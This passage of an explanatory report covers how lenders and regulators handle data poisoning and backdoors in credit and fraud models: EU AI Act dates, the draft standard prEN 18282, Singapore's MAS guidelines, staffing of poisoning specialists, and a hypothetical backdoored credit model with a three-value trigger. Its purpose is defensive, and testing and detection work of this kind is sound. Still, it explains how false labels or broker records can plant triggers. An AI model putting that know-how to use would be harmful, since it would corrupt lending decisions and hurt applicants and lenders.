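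The Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. According to William Fry, an Irish law firm, this category has no equivalent exemption for fraud detection. A health insurer's pricing model stays high-risk even if it can also help find fraud, unless the fraud function is a separate system with its own purpose. Systems used only for managing claims are not in this category.

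In health care, small differences in purpose can decide whether a system is high-risk. In examples published by the AI Act Service Desk, a public authority's system that checks whether people are eligible for a mammogram is high-risk, while one that only identifies people who need preventive care may not be. Both could be trained on the same patient records, so poisoned records could harm patients through either system.

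Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, including credit scoring. Systems embedded in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley attributes the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems mainly to the late arrival of technical standards. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

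Systems already in use may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system that went into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that introduced a credit model in November 2027 could keep using it without meeting Article 15, even if the model already contained a backdoor. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline.

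### Clauses on poisoning in prEN 18282

prEN 18282, the draft AI cybersecurity standard that CEN-CENELEC issued in May 2026 at the Commission's request, is meant to give Article 15 practical content. If the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities will presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, although they can still challenge this.

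CEN-CENELEC publishes the draft's introduction, scope, list of clauses and many of its definitions for free. Readers have to buy the full text, and DIN, the German standards institute, sells its edition from 149.80 euros.

The clauses follow the order of a risk assessment. A provider describes the system's circumstances, identifies its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, and decides which risks matter. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. Clause 10.1 covers measures against data poisoning and clause 10.2 measures against model poisoning. Each has five parts, which match the five verbs in Article 15. The examples in this table show what a lender might do under each heading and are not requirements of the draft.

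| Heading | Data poisoning (10.1) | Model poisoning (10.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Record who set each label and limit unverified records from each source | Check the origin of pre-trained components and choose the random numbers used in training |
| Detect | Have a second person re-examine a random sample of labels | Search the weights for traces of a backdoor |
| Respond | Stop retraining and preserve the suspect data | Stop the model from approving loans on its own |
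| Resolve | Remove the false records and retrain | Rebuild the model from trusted records |
| Control | Decide by a vote of sub-models trained on separate data | Cap the loans a model may approve without review |

The separate heading for control is useful because some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. A cap on automatic approvals would qualify.

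CEN-CENELEC's draft defines some terms more broadly than usual. Its definition of data poisoning includes the manipulation of data that a system retrieves or reads while in use. This would cover false documents in a database that a bank's chatbot searches, and false rows among TabPFN's examples. The draft also defines integrity as accuracy and completeness. By that definition, a file of loans with false labels lacks integrity even if nobody broke in to change it. UK supervisors leave "data and system integrity" undefined, so the draft's definition could help a British bank that wanted to interpret the phrase broadly.

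Clause 11.4 covers "poisoning resistance testing", a term that appears in none of the bank supervisors' guidance discussed so far. In the May draft it takes up less than a page and has no subdivisions, while the clause on adversarial testing has separate parts on choosing attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. A lender needs the same information about a poisoning test. An attacker who controls labels is much stronger than one who can only submit applications, so a good result against the weaker attacker may be no evidence that the model can resist the stronger one. Another clause covers the events in a system's life that call for testing, which matters for a model that changes every month.

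Acceptance criteria are in clause 11.9, the last of the testing requirements, which is less than a page long. CEN-CENELEC intends the whole standard to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. For poisoning, a single fixed number of records would be a poor criterion, because the two insurance models that Kühlem and colleagues tested differed so widely. A more useful criterion would require the provider to run a poisoning exercise on its own model, with limits set beforehand.

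The number of trials matters too. If a vendor reports that its safeguards stopped all ten poisoning attempts in a test, and the attempts were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. If the safeguards stopped 60 out of 60, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the vendor tried.

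Clause 12 covers documentation. Providers record the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks they considered, along with their measures and tests. The final part, clause 12.7, covers the instructions for use. It matters most to a buyer because, under the Act, deployers receive these instructions, while the technical documentation is for authorities and certification bodies.

### Organisational controls and alternative measures

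The draft's recommended organisational controls are in Annex B, which is informative, meaning that a provider can ignore its advice and still claim to follow the standard. The annex covers an AI management system, good software engineering practice, and the inclusion of AI in the organisation's information security management. The draft's scope includes organisational solutions, and a control may be organisational, but no clause or annex heading refers to the skills or independence of the people who run the tests. A provider could let the developers of a credit model design the poisoning test, choose the limits and interpret the results. UK bank rules are stricter on this point, with separate reporting lines for validators.

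A provider may also use alternative measures if a particular technique is "not reasonably attainable" and the provider can justify the alternative in its technical documentation. This exception is sensible because a rigid list of techniques would force some providers to run useless tests. Trigger inversion in its usual form does not work on decision trees, for example, and nobody has a reliable way to remove backdoors from language models. But the provider writes the justification itself, and an ordinary deployer has no right to see it. Unlike a single bank, an authority that read many such justifications might notice that vendors were using the exception to avoid expensive tests.

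CEN-CENELEC also states that the standard does not replace data governance requirements. A separate draft, prEN 18284, will cover data quality and governance. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that this draft should go to public consultation in September. Recording who supplied and labelled each loan's data helps both to maintain data quality and to protect against poisoning, so providers will need to read the two standards together.

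### Status since July 2026

The public enquiry on the cybersecurity draft opened in May and closed in July, on dates that varied between countries. The national institutes' comments must now be resolved before the draft can go to a formal vote. It appears to have still been a draft in early December. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission had by then cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. That standard covers quality management, so a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not with Article 15.

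There is little public evidence of what anyone thought of the draft. Neither the Lithuanian page for the CEN-CENELEC enquiry nor the British one, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, shows any comments, though people may have objected by email, which BSI also accepts. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, had asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. More openness would help banks and hospitals, which will depend on the tests that vendors and other participants agree on.

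Some vendors may not need the standard. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies certain conditions in that law. A bank whose vendor relies on this provision should ask whether the vendor's assessment covered poisoned training data.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has also drafted a more general standard, EN 304 223. The draft, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), went through public enquiry between September and November 2025. It is not specific to high-risk systems, so a bank could use it in a contract for a fraud model that the AI Act leaves out. But the Commission has not cited it under the Act, so following it creates no presumption that a credit model meets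 Article 15.

### Evidence and tests available to a buyer

A bank that uses a purchased credit model as sold has few rights to evidence about poisoning. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the model's accuracy and the level of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. The bank can use this requirement to ask whether the tests included poisoning, but not to demand the training records, the weights or the full test report.

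An institution that becomes a provider has more rights. Under the July amendment, the original provider must give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. An original provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. All parties must also respect trade secrets, which could limit access to training data.

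| Position of the bank | Evidence the law provides | Tests it can normally run |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a credit model as sold | Instructions for use, with declared accuracy and tested level of cybersecurity | Tests of inputs and outputs; searches of the weights only if the contract allows them |
| Changes the system and becomes the provider | Technical documentation, known failure modes and targeted access, unless the exception applies | Tests of the delivered model and of its own retraining |
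| Builds a system around a bought component | Information and access specified in a written agreement with the supplier | Poisoning exercises on its own pipeline; tests of the component as agreed |

A bank that modifies a system can gain a stronger right to test it, but then has to meet all the provider's obligations. Few banks would do this just to obtain documents. The rights also begin only when the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 for credit models, so a bank that signs a contract before then has to negotiate for them.

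In the contract, the bank should ask for the full results of a poisoning exercise, including the testers' assumptions about the attacker, and for any alternative measures and the vendor's reasons for choosing them. The bank also needs the vendor to commit to repeating the tests after specified changes, because a report on last year's model may be of little use in judging this year's. A list of training data sources and each one's share would let the bank see, for instance, that one small broker had supplied every loan of a certain kind.

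The bank cannot repeat the poisoning exercise on a finished model, because that requires the vendor's training pipeline. It can benchmark the model against one trained on its own loans, and it can submit invented applications to look for simple triggers. If a form has 20 fields with ten common values each, there are 1,140 ways to choose three fields and 1,000 combinations of values for each choice, or 1.14 million combinations. At a million queries a day, the bank could take one application that should be refused and test every combination on it in a little over a day.

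An approval would not prove a backdoor, since a higher income or a smaller loan can be a good reason to approve. The analyst would look for combinations that should not affect the decision. The search also quickly becomes impractical, because 100 possible values in each field give 1.14 billion combinations, which would take more than three years to test at the same rate. Such a search would not find a backdoor based on digital signatures. If the vendor also supplies the weights, the bank can adapt the detectors from the TrojAI programme.

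## Singapore's guidelines on AI risk management

The headings of the draft European standard cover poisoning tests but not the skills of the people who run them. By contrast, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects banks, insurers and other financial institutions to have enough capable people to manage the risks of AI. It states this in its guidelines of October 2026, which it developed over more than two years, starting with a review of what banks already did.

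### The 2024 review of banks

MAS reviewed a selection of banks in mid-2024. That December, it published *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), which describes the practices it wanted others to learn from. Many of the banks' models were based on decision trees, such as XGBoost, and were used to detect fraud and money laundering. MAS was collecting good practices, so its observations do not show how common bad ones were.

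One bank had an independent unit validate all its AI. Most other banks did this only for AI with a higher risk rating and had the rest reviewed by developers who hadn't built it but might work in the same unit as those who had. Banks had also invested in their validators' technical expertise, which MAS describes as expertise in AI. A bank could meet that description by hiring data scientists who have never studied attacks on AI.

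The banks tested robustness in many ways, including varying the inputs, comparing results between periods and customer groups, looking for patterns in the errors, and trying values outside the range of the training data. Some banks also did adversarial testing or red teaming. MAS presents these exercises as showing how a model behaves with unexpected inputs or conditions, so they test a finished model. A red team working this way would find a backdoor only if it happened to try the trigger. Looking for patterns in the errors might reveal the backdoor later, if victims' complaints showed that the frauds the model missed involved the same unusual amount and hour.

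The banks' record-keeping would be more useful against poisoning. They tracked the lineage and integrity of data while staff cleaned and labelled it, and they recorded the code, software versions, settings and random seeds that a third party would need to repeat the training. They kept versions of the data and model weights as well as the code. A bank that discovered false labels could use these records to find the last model trained without those labels. But a lineage record can show only that a label came from a customer's dispute, not whether the dispute was honest.

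A few banks had built shared stores of ready-made model inputs, such as a customer's debt-to-income ratio. A corrupted input could affect every model that uses it, but the store's records would help the bank find those models.

MAS also described banks that let fraud models update automatically. These banks had to justify the arrangement and define what could change. For example, they might allow retraining on recent data but not a new model design. They also applied stricter monitoring and extra checks for drift and data quality. These controls limit the damage from a careless redesign, but a fraudster could still poison the model by filing false disputes, because the system automatically accepts new data for retraining. MAS recognised that scammers actively try to evade detection and treated this as a reason to update models often, but each update also gives them another chance to poison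 the model.

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* describes training for employees and senior executives in using AI effectively and responsibly, and centres of excellence that some banks had set up to promote good practice. MAS left cybersecurity and general data governance to its other publications, including a July 2024 paper on generative AI that discussed the manipulation of models.

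### From observations to a draft

On 13 November 2025, MAS proposed AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions. According to its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), the guidelines cover oversight, risk management systems, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the capabilities and capacity needed for AI.

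Unlike the American bank guidance, MAS's draft mentions data poisoning. Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025) reports that MAS listed it among its examples of risk, along with prompt injection. But MAS's example was poisoning that compromises a generative model's answers, so a bank could conclude that only its chatbot needed protection, even though a fraud model that learns from customers' disputes is easier for an outsider to poison.

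According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, the proposed controls would require institutions to ensure that their data was representative, of high quality and fit for purpose. Before deployment, AI would need an independent review as well as a technology and cybersecurity review. Both reviews could miss data poisoning if the independent reviewers checked only performance and the security reviewers checked only the network. To prevent this, a bank would have to make one of them responsible for checking who could have influenced the training data.

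According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the proposal would also require institutions to ensure the competence and "proper conduct" of the people who develop AI, and to review regularly whether the relevant staff had adequate capabilities and capacity to manage its risks. The mention of conduct is useful because some of the people most likely to poison data are insiders. The survey by Grosse and colleagues describes labellers who sabotaged their own work. They were competent enough, so checking their qualifications would not have revealed the problem.

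To decide how much control each use of AI needed, institutions would consider at least its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it. These factors did not include outsiders' influence over the training data, though an institution could add it.

On 20 March 2026, while MAS was still considering the responses, it announced a handbook from Project MindForge, an industry collaboration that initially focused on the risks of generative AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes a consortium of 24 members, including banks, insurers and capital market firms. The handbook follows the draft's four subjects and comes with case studies. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), it covers traditional, generative and agentic AI. A handbook like this would be a good place for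 a worked poisoning exercise, because a small insurer could copy one more easily than design its own.

A separate bank association handbook, published four days later, deals only with generative AI. Rajah & Tann Asia describes a spreadsheet that shows which stage of a system's life each safeguard belongs to, with case studies on summarising documents and writing code. A similar spreadsheet for fraud models could place label checks before retraining and backdoor searches after it.

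### The industry's objections

ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 members in Asia's financial markets, supported the draft's aims but objected to many of its details. Several of its objections affect what an institution would do about poisoning.

MAS had proposed a dedicated committee for institutions with material overall exposure to AI risk. ASIFMA replied that most of its members already had committees that could do the work. The objection is reasonable because a new committee with no knowledge of poisoning would be no better at finding it than an existing one. It matters more that the security team, the validators and the data owners have to agree on who investigates a suspicious model.

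ASIFMA also wanted complexity to count for less in risk ratings, arguing that a simple model can seriously affect clients while a complex internal tool may do little harm. That is true of impact, but complexity can also make a model easier to poison, as Kühlem and colleagues found with their insurance fraud model. An institution that dropped complexity from its risk rating would need another way to account for that vulnerability.

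Most ASIFMA members wanted the guidelines to cover suppliers' AI only when an institution buys it, not when a supplier uses it in its own operations. A bank can hardly inspect every supplier's email assistant, but this limit would also exclude AI that can affect the bank's data. For example, a credit bureau might use a model to fill in missing incomes in a file that the bank then uses to train its credit model. Poisoning the bureau's model could put false records into the bank's training data, even though the bank never bought that model. A better limit would exclude suppliers' AI only if it cannot affect the bank's decisions or data.

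MAS proposed that institutions do "compensatory testing" where a vendor disclosed too little. ASIFMA asked what would count as inadequate disclosure. That is a fair question, but backdoors that no test can find are a harder problem. If a model might have one, a bank without access to the training process may have to restrict what the model can decide.

ASIFMA called it unrealistic to expect institutions to reproduce the results of machine-learning models, and suggested checking instead whether their methods could be audited. This is a practical concern for a large language model or one that changes continuously, but a bank can usually repeat the training of a decision-tree model if the seed was recorded. If the bank only audited the written method, it would not detect changes that someone had made to the model after training.

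ASIFMA also asked for confirmation that independent reviews after deployment could rely on operational performance results, and that periodic revalidation might then be unnecessary. This would save work on low-risk tools, but it would be a mistake for a model that might contain a backdoor, since a well-designed backdoor barely changes those results.

ASIFMA more helpfully suggested that other controls could sometimes replace kill switches, which disable an AI system at once. These controls include sending cases to a fallback system or disabling only part of the AI. A lender that suspected a backdoor in its credit model could keep the model running but send every approval to a loan officer. It would lose less business than with a complete shutdown, and could watch for further uses of the backdoor's trigger.

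### The guidelines of October 2026

MAS issued the final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, so a bank's fraud model is included, whereas the EU's list of high-risk systems exempts fraud detection. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* and The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* describe the main expectations, and a comparison with the draft shows that the industry got much of what it wanted:

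| Subject | Draft of November 2025 | ASIFMA's request | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | A dedicated one if AI risk is material | Permission to use existing bodies | Existing structures are enough if they give adequate oversight and coordination |
| Time to prepare | 12 months | A longer or phased transition | 12 months for some sections and 24 for the others |
| Minor uses of AI | Basic policies for everyone, with more for AI built into business processes | Clearer limits for low-risk tools | Basic policies are enough if poor performance is unlikely to do material harm |
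| Third-party AI | Bought AI and AI within suppliers' services | Only AI that the institution buys, with responsibility shared | The institution is accountable for AI in the services it delivers, whoever developed or operates it |

MAS conceded least on accountability for third-party AI. A bank that bought a backdoored credit model could not defend itself to its supervisor by blaming the vendor. The Business Times reports that institutions should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a third-party service if they cannot reduce the risk to a level they accept. This is a sensible response to the limits of testing if the bank has already arranged an alternative.

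The controls in The Business Times' summary include data governance, testing, cybersecurity, monitoring and change management. These categories are broad enough to include a data-poisoning exercise but do not require one. The Straits Times adds that credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls because they can have a high impact on customers. A bank that ranked its models only by customer impact might test its credit model thoroughly and its fraud model less, even though the fraud model is more exposed to attack.

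Sections 3 and 4, on oversight and risk management systems, apply from 7 October 2027. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to meet sections 5 and 6, which Digital Policy Alert describes as covering life-cycle controls and capability. The first phase includes the inventory, which should record the training data for each system, according to The Straits Times. The second phase covers rigorous testing and skilled staff. This order makes sense because a bank has to know which models share a data source before it can decide what to test. But a fraud model that retrains monthly will retrain about 22 times between December 2026 and the October 2028 deadline for testing. MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, and could use that consultation to address backdoors like those that Hu and colleagues planted.

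### Evidence of adequate capability

MAS's expectation about staff is broader than the American phrase "appropriate expertise" because it includes capacity. A bank may employ someone who can build and find backdoors but has no time to do it. Suppose the bank has eight important models, and a yearly poisoning exercise takes ten working days for each. Checking the labels of two fraud models takes another half-day per model each month. The total is 80 + 12 = 92 days, or about two-fifths of a 220-day working year. Investigating the eleven flags from the earlier example of 200 models would raise the specialist's total to 147 days. An examiner could compare such an estimate with the hours the bank has set aside.

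The expectation extends to poisoning only if the institution itself has assessed it as a material risk, in which case it needs people who can manage that risk. A bank whose assessment omits poisoning can present a team of good statisticians and say that their capabilities are adequate. An examiner should therefore first ask who assessed the risk of poisoning and on what evidence.

An examiner could quickly test the inventory by naming one credit bureau file and asking the bank for every model trained on it, including those that use it through a shared store of inputs. The examiner could then choose an old version of one model and ask the bank to rebuild it from its records. Difficulty with either request would suggest that the bank could not trace or undo data poisoning.

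A report on a poisoning exercise would be better evidence than a training certificate. It should state what the attacker could do, how many false records were inserted, and which limits the bank had set beforehand. The examiner would also want to see what the bank changed afterwards. If 50 false disputes created a backdoor and the bank did nothing, the exercise would show technical skill but not effective challenge.

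A blind test could measure skill more directly. Internal audit or an outside laboratory could give the bank's specialists ten versions of a fraud model, five of them with backdoors, and ask them to pick out the five. Someone guessing would get all five right once in 252 attempts and at least four right about 10% of the time, so four correct answers would be weak evidence. The specialists would also need a second round with a different kind of backdoor, because they might have learned to recognise only one kind.

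MAS expects controls to be proportionate to risk, so a small lender could pay a laboratory to do most of this work. The lender would still be accountable for the model, and would need at least one employee who understood the laboratory's assumptions and could get the model restricted if the results were bad.

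## A team for one lender: skills, reporting lines and response to a suspected attack

A lender with only a few models can buy most of this expertise, but one with hundreds has enough work to employ its own specialists. Suppose such a lender has its head office in Ireland, owns a small bank in the United States and uses 200 models. It bought 60 as finished products and trained the other 140 itself. It retrains 15 of those 140 at least once a quarter and the remaining 125 once a year or less. Its scores, costs and staff numbers are also invented, and a real institution would have to use its own.

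### Ranking the models

A ten-day poisoning exercise on each of the 140 models would take 1,400 working days a year, or more than six people's full time. The lender therefore has to choose. Microsoft's AI red team has the same problem. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, explain that the team starts from the damage an attack could do and works backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. The lender can do something similar by giving each model two scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them:

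priority = harm × exposure

Harm is the damage an attacker who controlled the model could do before anyone noticed. It depends on what the model is allowed to decide without review and how long a wrong decision takes to discover. The lender scores its own losses and the harm to customers separately and uses the higher score, because a wrongful refusal mainly hurts the applicant. Exposure is how easily someone with a motive could alter the training data or the weights. A model scores 5 if any customer can influence its labels, and 1 if only a few employees can change the data and a colleague checks their changes.

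| Model | Harm | Exposure | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud, retrained monthly on customers' disputes | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Consumer credit, trained partly on a broker's records | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Small-business credit, bought from a vendor | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Mortgage credit, trained on the lender's own loans | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Customer-service chatbot, fine-tuned from a public model | 2 | 4 | 8 |
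| Marketing offers | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Cash needs of branches | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a model ranks low if nobody outside the lender can reach it or if it isn't used for important decisions. The scores are too rough for the difference between 12 and 10 to mean much, so the lender uses them only to sort its models into groups. Twelve models score 15 or more, and 38 score between 8 and 14. The other 150 score lower and get an entry in the inventory and a record of where their data came from.

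Banks have traditionally ranked models by financial impact, importance to regulators and complexity, according to *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* by the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey recommends adding factors such as a model's autonomy and the sensitivity of its data. Neither set of factors measures exposure to attack, so the lender needs a separate score for it.

Because models share data, the lender ranks its data sources as well. Each year it also picks two low-ranked models at random and tests them as thoroughly as the top group. Two tests are unlikely to catch an attack, but they may show that a score understates how easy the model is to poison or how much it matters.

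The ranking gives an estimate of the work:

| Task | Working days a year |
|---|---|
| Poisoning exercises on the nine top-group models that the lender trains, ten days each | 90 |
| Exercises on two models picked at random | 20 |
| Tests and review of vendors' evidence for the three top-group models it bought, five days each | 15 |
| Review of data sources and vendors' evidence for the middle group, one day each | 38 |
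| Monthly label checks on six frequently retrained models, half a day each | 36 |
| Investigating eleven flags from backdoor detectors, as in the earlier example, five days each | 55 |
| Total | 254 |

One person works about 220 days a year, so the lender needs two people. That leaves 186 days for suspected attacks, learning new methods and exercises that take longer than planned. Exercises will probably overrun in the first year, before anyone has built copies of the training pipelines.

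### Skills and roles

| Skill | Who holds it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Two specialists | Design attacks, train poisoned copies of models, adapt and run detectors |
| Data engineering and lineage | Engineers who run the training pipelines | Record who supplied and labelled each record; find every model that used a given file |
| Forensics | The security team's incident investigators | Copy and protect evidence; look for intruders and dishonest employees |
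| Statistics | Validators and fraud analysts | Judge whether a suspicious pattern could be chance |
| Model validation | Validators who took no part in the test | Decide whether a model may stay in use or return to it |
| Law | A lawyer in the compliance department | Decide what the lender must report and what it owes customers |
| Procurement | The manager of vendor contracts | Obtain training records, rights to test and prompt warnings from vendors |

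Only adversarial testing is likely to require new staff. The lender's existing staff can do the rest, but they need to know that it is part of their job and set aside time for it. The data engineers have the largest extra task, which is to provide a separate copy of each important pipeline. The specialists can do little without these copies. Tools may be harder to get than people. In McKinsey's survey, 25% of banks had dedicated teams to validate generative and agentic AI, but only 4% had built dedicated tools. These figures don't cover poisoning, for which tools are probably scarcer still.

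Two such specialists may be impossible to find. Liming Brotcke, a former head of model validation at the American bank Ally, explains why in RMA's *The Challenges of Model Risk Management Oversight of Cybersecurity*. Modellers typically need a master's degree or doctorate, which takes at least 18 months, and then two or more years of practice before they can work with little supervision. Becoming a competent security professional takes the equivalent of a computer science degree and five years' experience. Someone who trained in both, one after the other, would need more than eight years after a first degree.

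Brotcke was writing about a different task, validators' review of the models that security teams use to spot intruders, but the knowledge gap is much the same. Brotcke also notes that validators have learned new fields before, including money laundering, and that most banks have validated their anti-money-laundering models, which suggests the gap can be closed. Brotcke advises assessing what the validation team lacks, then hiring people or using outside expertise.

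The lender could therefore hire one security engineer who has worked with machine learning and retrain one of its validators. The two would run every exercise together. The lender shouldn't insist on particular degrees. A leader of Microsoft's red team wrote in SC Media that the team includes people who never finished college. An applicant can show the relevant ability in a day by planting a backdoor in a small credit model and explaining how someone else might find it.

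### Four reporting lines

The lender could place the two specialists in model validation or in security. It could also share the cost of a laboratory with other lenders, or hire outside testers. The costs below are based on these assumptions: 150,000 euros a year for a specialist, 1,500 euros a day for an outside tester, and a budget of 1.2 million euros for a laboratory shared by twenty lenders.

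| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Yearly cost | Speed after an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in validation | Separate from developers, with power to stop a model | Models, training records and outcomes; access logs on request | €300,000 | Hours |
| Specialists in security | Separate from developers, with less say over models | Access logs and systems; models and outcomes on request | €300,000 | Hours |
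| Shared laboratory | Separate from the lender, though its members pay for it | What members and vendors agree to send | €60,000 | Weeks |
| Outside testers | Separate from the lender, but want further contracts | What the contract allows | €381,000 for 254 days | Days or weeks |

Banks disagree about who should manage the risks of AI in general. *Banks split over AI risk management* describes one camp that treats AI as a model risk for specialist teams and another that treats it as an enterprise-wide risk for senior leaders to oversee. The second view has some merit for poisoning, because an investigation needs people from several departments. But senior leaders cannot run a poisoning exercise, so a department still has to employ people who can.

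JPMorgan Chase has an AI red team in security. Its advertisement for a *Lead Security Engineer* on that team places the job in the cybersecurity and technology controls department and asks for experience in attacking generative AI and machine-learning systems. The bank also puts security engineers in its development teams to build in safety controls, according to Fortune's *JPMorgan CISO says three trends play a role* (2024). These engineers get early access to new systems, and one could prevent a good deal of poisoning by adding label checks to a pipeline before anyone uses it. That engineer would be a poor choice to test the checks later because they designed them.

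Specialists placed in the security function would work beside the forensic investigators and others who think about attackers every day, but they may spend most of their time on chatbots. Microsoft's red team began in 2018 with conventional software vulnerabilities and evasion attacks on older kinds of model, and moved to generative AI as the company released more of it. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products, but none of the five case studies that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe involves altered training data. Feffer and Sinha (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A lender could make this mistake if its board heard each quarter about attacks on the chatbot and assumed that somebody was also testing the fraud model.

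For this lender, validation is the better place for the specialists. Validators already have the models, the training records and the later outcomes, and they can refuse to approve a model. They also have a reason to care about decision trees, which the lender uses for most of its work and which seldom interest a red team. The specialists will need a written right to read logs and a named contact in security, or they will lose days asking for permission after an alert.

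The specialists work only on what a model has learned. They leave scanning model files for malicious code and testing passwords to the security team, whose head might otherwise object that they were duplicating its work. When both teams investigate the same incident, they keep a single case file so that the lender doesn't end up with two accounts of it.

The specialists should also leave repairs to others. Microsoft's red team, which the company describes as separate from the people who build the technology, only identifies risks, and product teams get the resources to fix them. At the lender, a developer should build each label check and the specialists should try to defeat it, in several rounds if necessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these rounds break-fix cycles and aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

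At these prices, employing two specialists is cheaper than hiring outside testers if the lender has more than 200 days of work a year, and it has 254. Outside testers are still worth hiring for about ten days a year to give the specialists a blind test, because nobody else at the lender understands the subject well enough to assess them.

The shared laboratory is the cheapest option but also the slowest. It would suit purchased models best, since one test can serve every member that uses the same model. The financial sector already shares information about threats through FS-ISAC, whose *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) sets out threats to AI and defences against them. A common list helps lenders describe an attack in the same terms, but testing models together would be a much bigger step. Members would have to trust the laboratory with valuable models, and the laboratory would need a way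 to tell one member about a weakness without exposing another.

### Small lenders and the duties of vendors

ISACA's *Financial services under threat by adversarial AI* advises anyone who deals with AI security to build a multi-disciplinary red team that tests constantly. This is not sensible for a lender with eight models, two of them important. Two ten-day exercises by outside testers would cost 30,000 euros at the assumed price, and even that might be too much to spend every year. The lender could instead test each model before first use and after a major change in its data, and rely between tests on cheaper measures such as a list of data sources, a limit on automatic approvals and an agreed fallback.

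Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, a provider's quality management must be in proportion to the size of its organisation, but small providers must still reach the level of protection the law requires. This is a reasonable compromise if authorities judge a small lender by what could go wrong with its models, without requiring it to have its own team.

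Small lenders may argue that vendors should bear the whole duty, because vendors train the models and can spread the cost over many customers. JPMorgan's security chief, Patrick Opet, made a related demand in a 2025 open letter to suppliers, quoted by Wired-Gov, asking for "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" rather than reliance on annual compliance checks. A vendor is more likely to provide this evidence to JPMorgan than to a lender with eight models, but small lenders could ask for it together, through a trade association or a shared laboratory.

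Vendors are best placed to run poisoning exercises on their own pipelines, since nobody else can. But a vendor may be the attacker, as Snoogle was, and even an honest vendor doesn't see which loans later default. Only the lender can compare approvals with repayments, cap what the model may decide and switch to an alternative. The contract can assign the testing to the vendor, as long as the lender keeps these duties and has somebody who can understand the vendor's report.

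### An alert about a credit model

The larger lender put its consumer credit model into service in January 2028 and retrains it every quarter on 150,000 past loan records, including 6,000 bought from a broker that arranges loans with several lenders. On Monday 4 September 2028, an analyst who has been comparing the model with a benchmark trained only on the lender's own loans notices a pattern in the applications that the model approved and the benchmark would have refused. Forty of them share the same three values: an amount ending in 85, "home repairs" as the purpose, and 29 months at the current address.

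The analyst then looks up the repayments and finds that 12 of the 40 borrowers have already missed one. The analyst should compare them with borrowers on other loans that the model approved against the benchmark, because these loans are riskier than average. One in ten of those borrowers has missed a payment, so the analyst would expect about four among the 40. If borrowers miss payments independently, the probability of 12 or more is about 0.04%. This figure is convincing only because the analyst chose the pattern before looking at the repayments. Someone who searched several thousand patterns for the worst repayments could easily find a result like this by chance.

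There may still be an innocent explanation. A supervisor writing in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that 38% of the major incidents reported by banks in 2025 had an IT change as their root cause, so the team checks whether anyone has recently altered the pipeline. It also checks whether a promotion for home repairs brought in unusual borrowers. The team protects the evidence without waiting for the results of these checks.

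McKinsey recommends that the first line manage incidents because it owns the model, so the head of consumer lending runs the response to a suspected attack. Because that person also has sales targets, the head of validation has written authority to take the model out of use, including at weekends, without asking the business first.

The forensic investigator copies the model's weights, the training records and labels, the code, the random seeds, the decision log and the broker's original files. The investigator also records a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The specialists work only on further copies. Nobody tells the broker yet, because an employee there might delete evidence.

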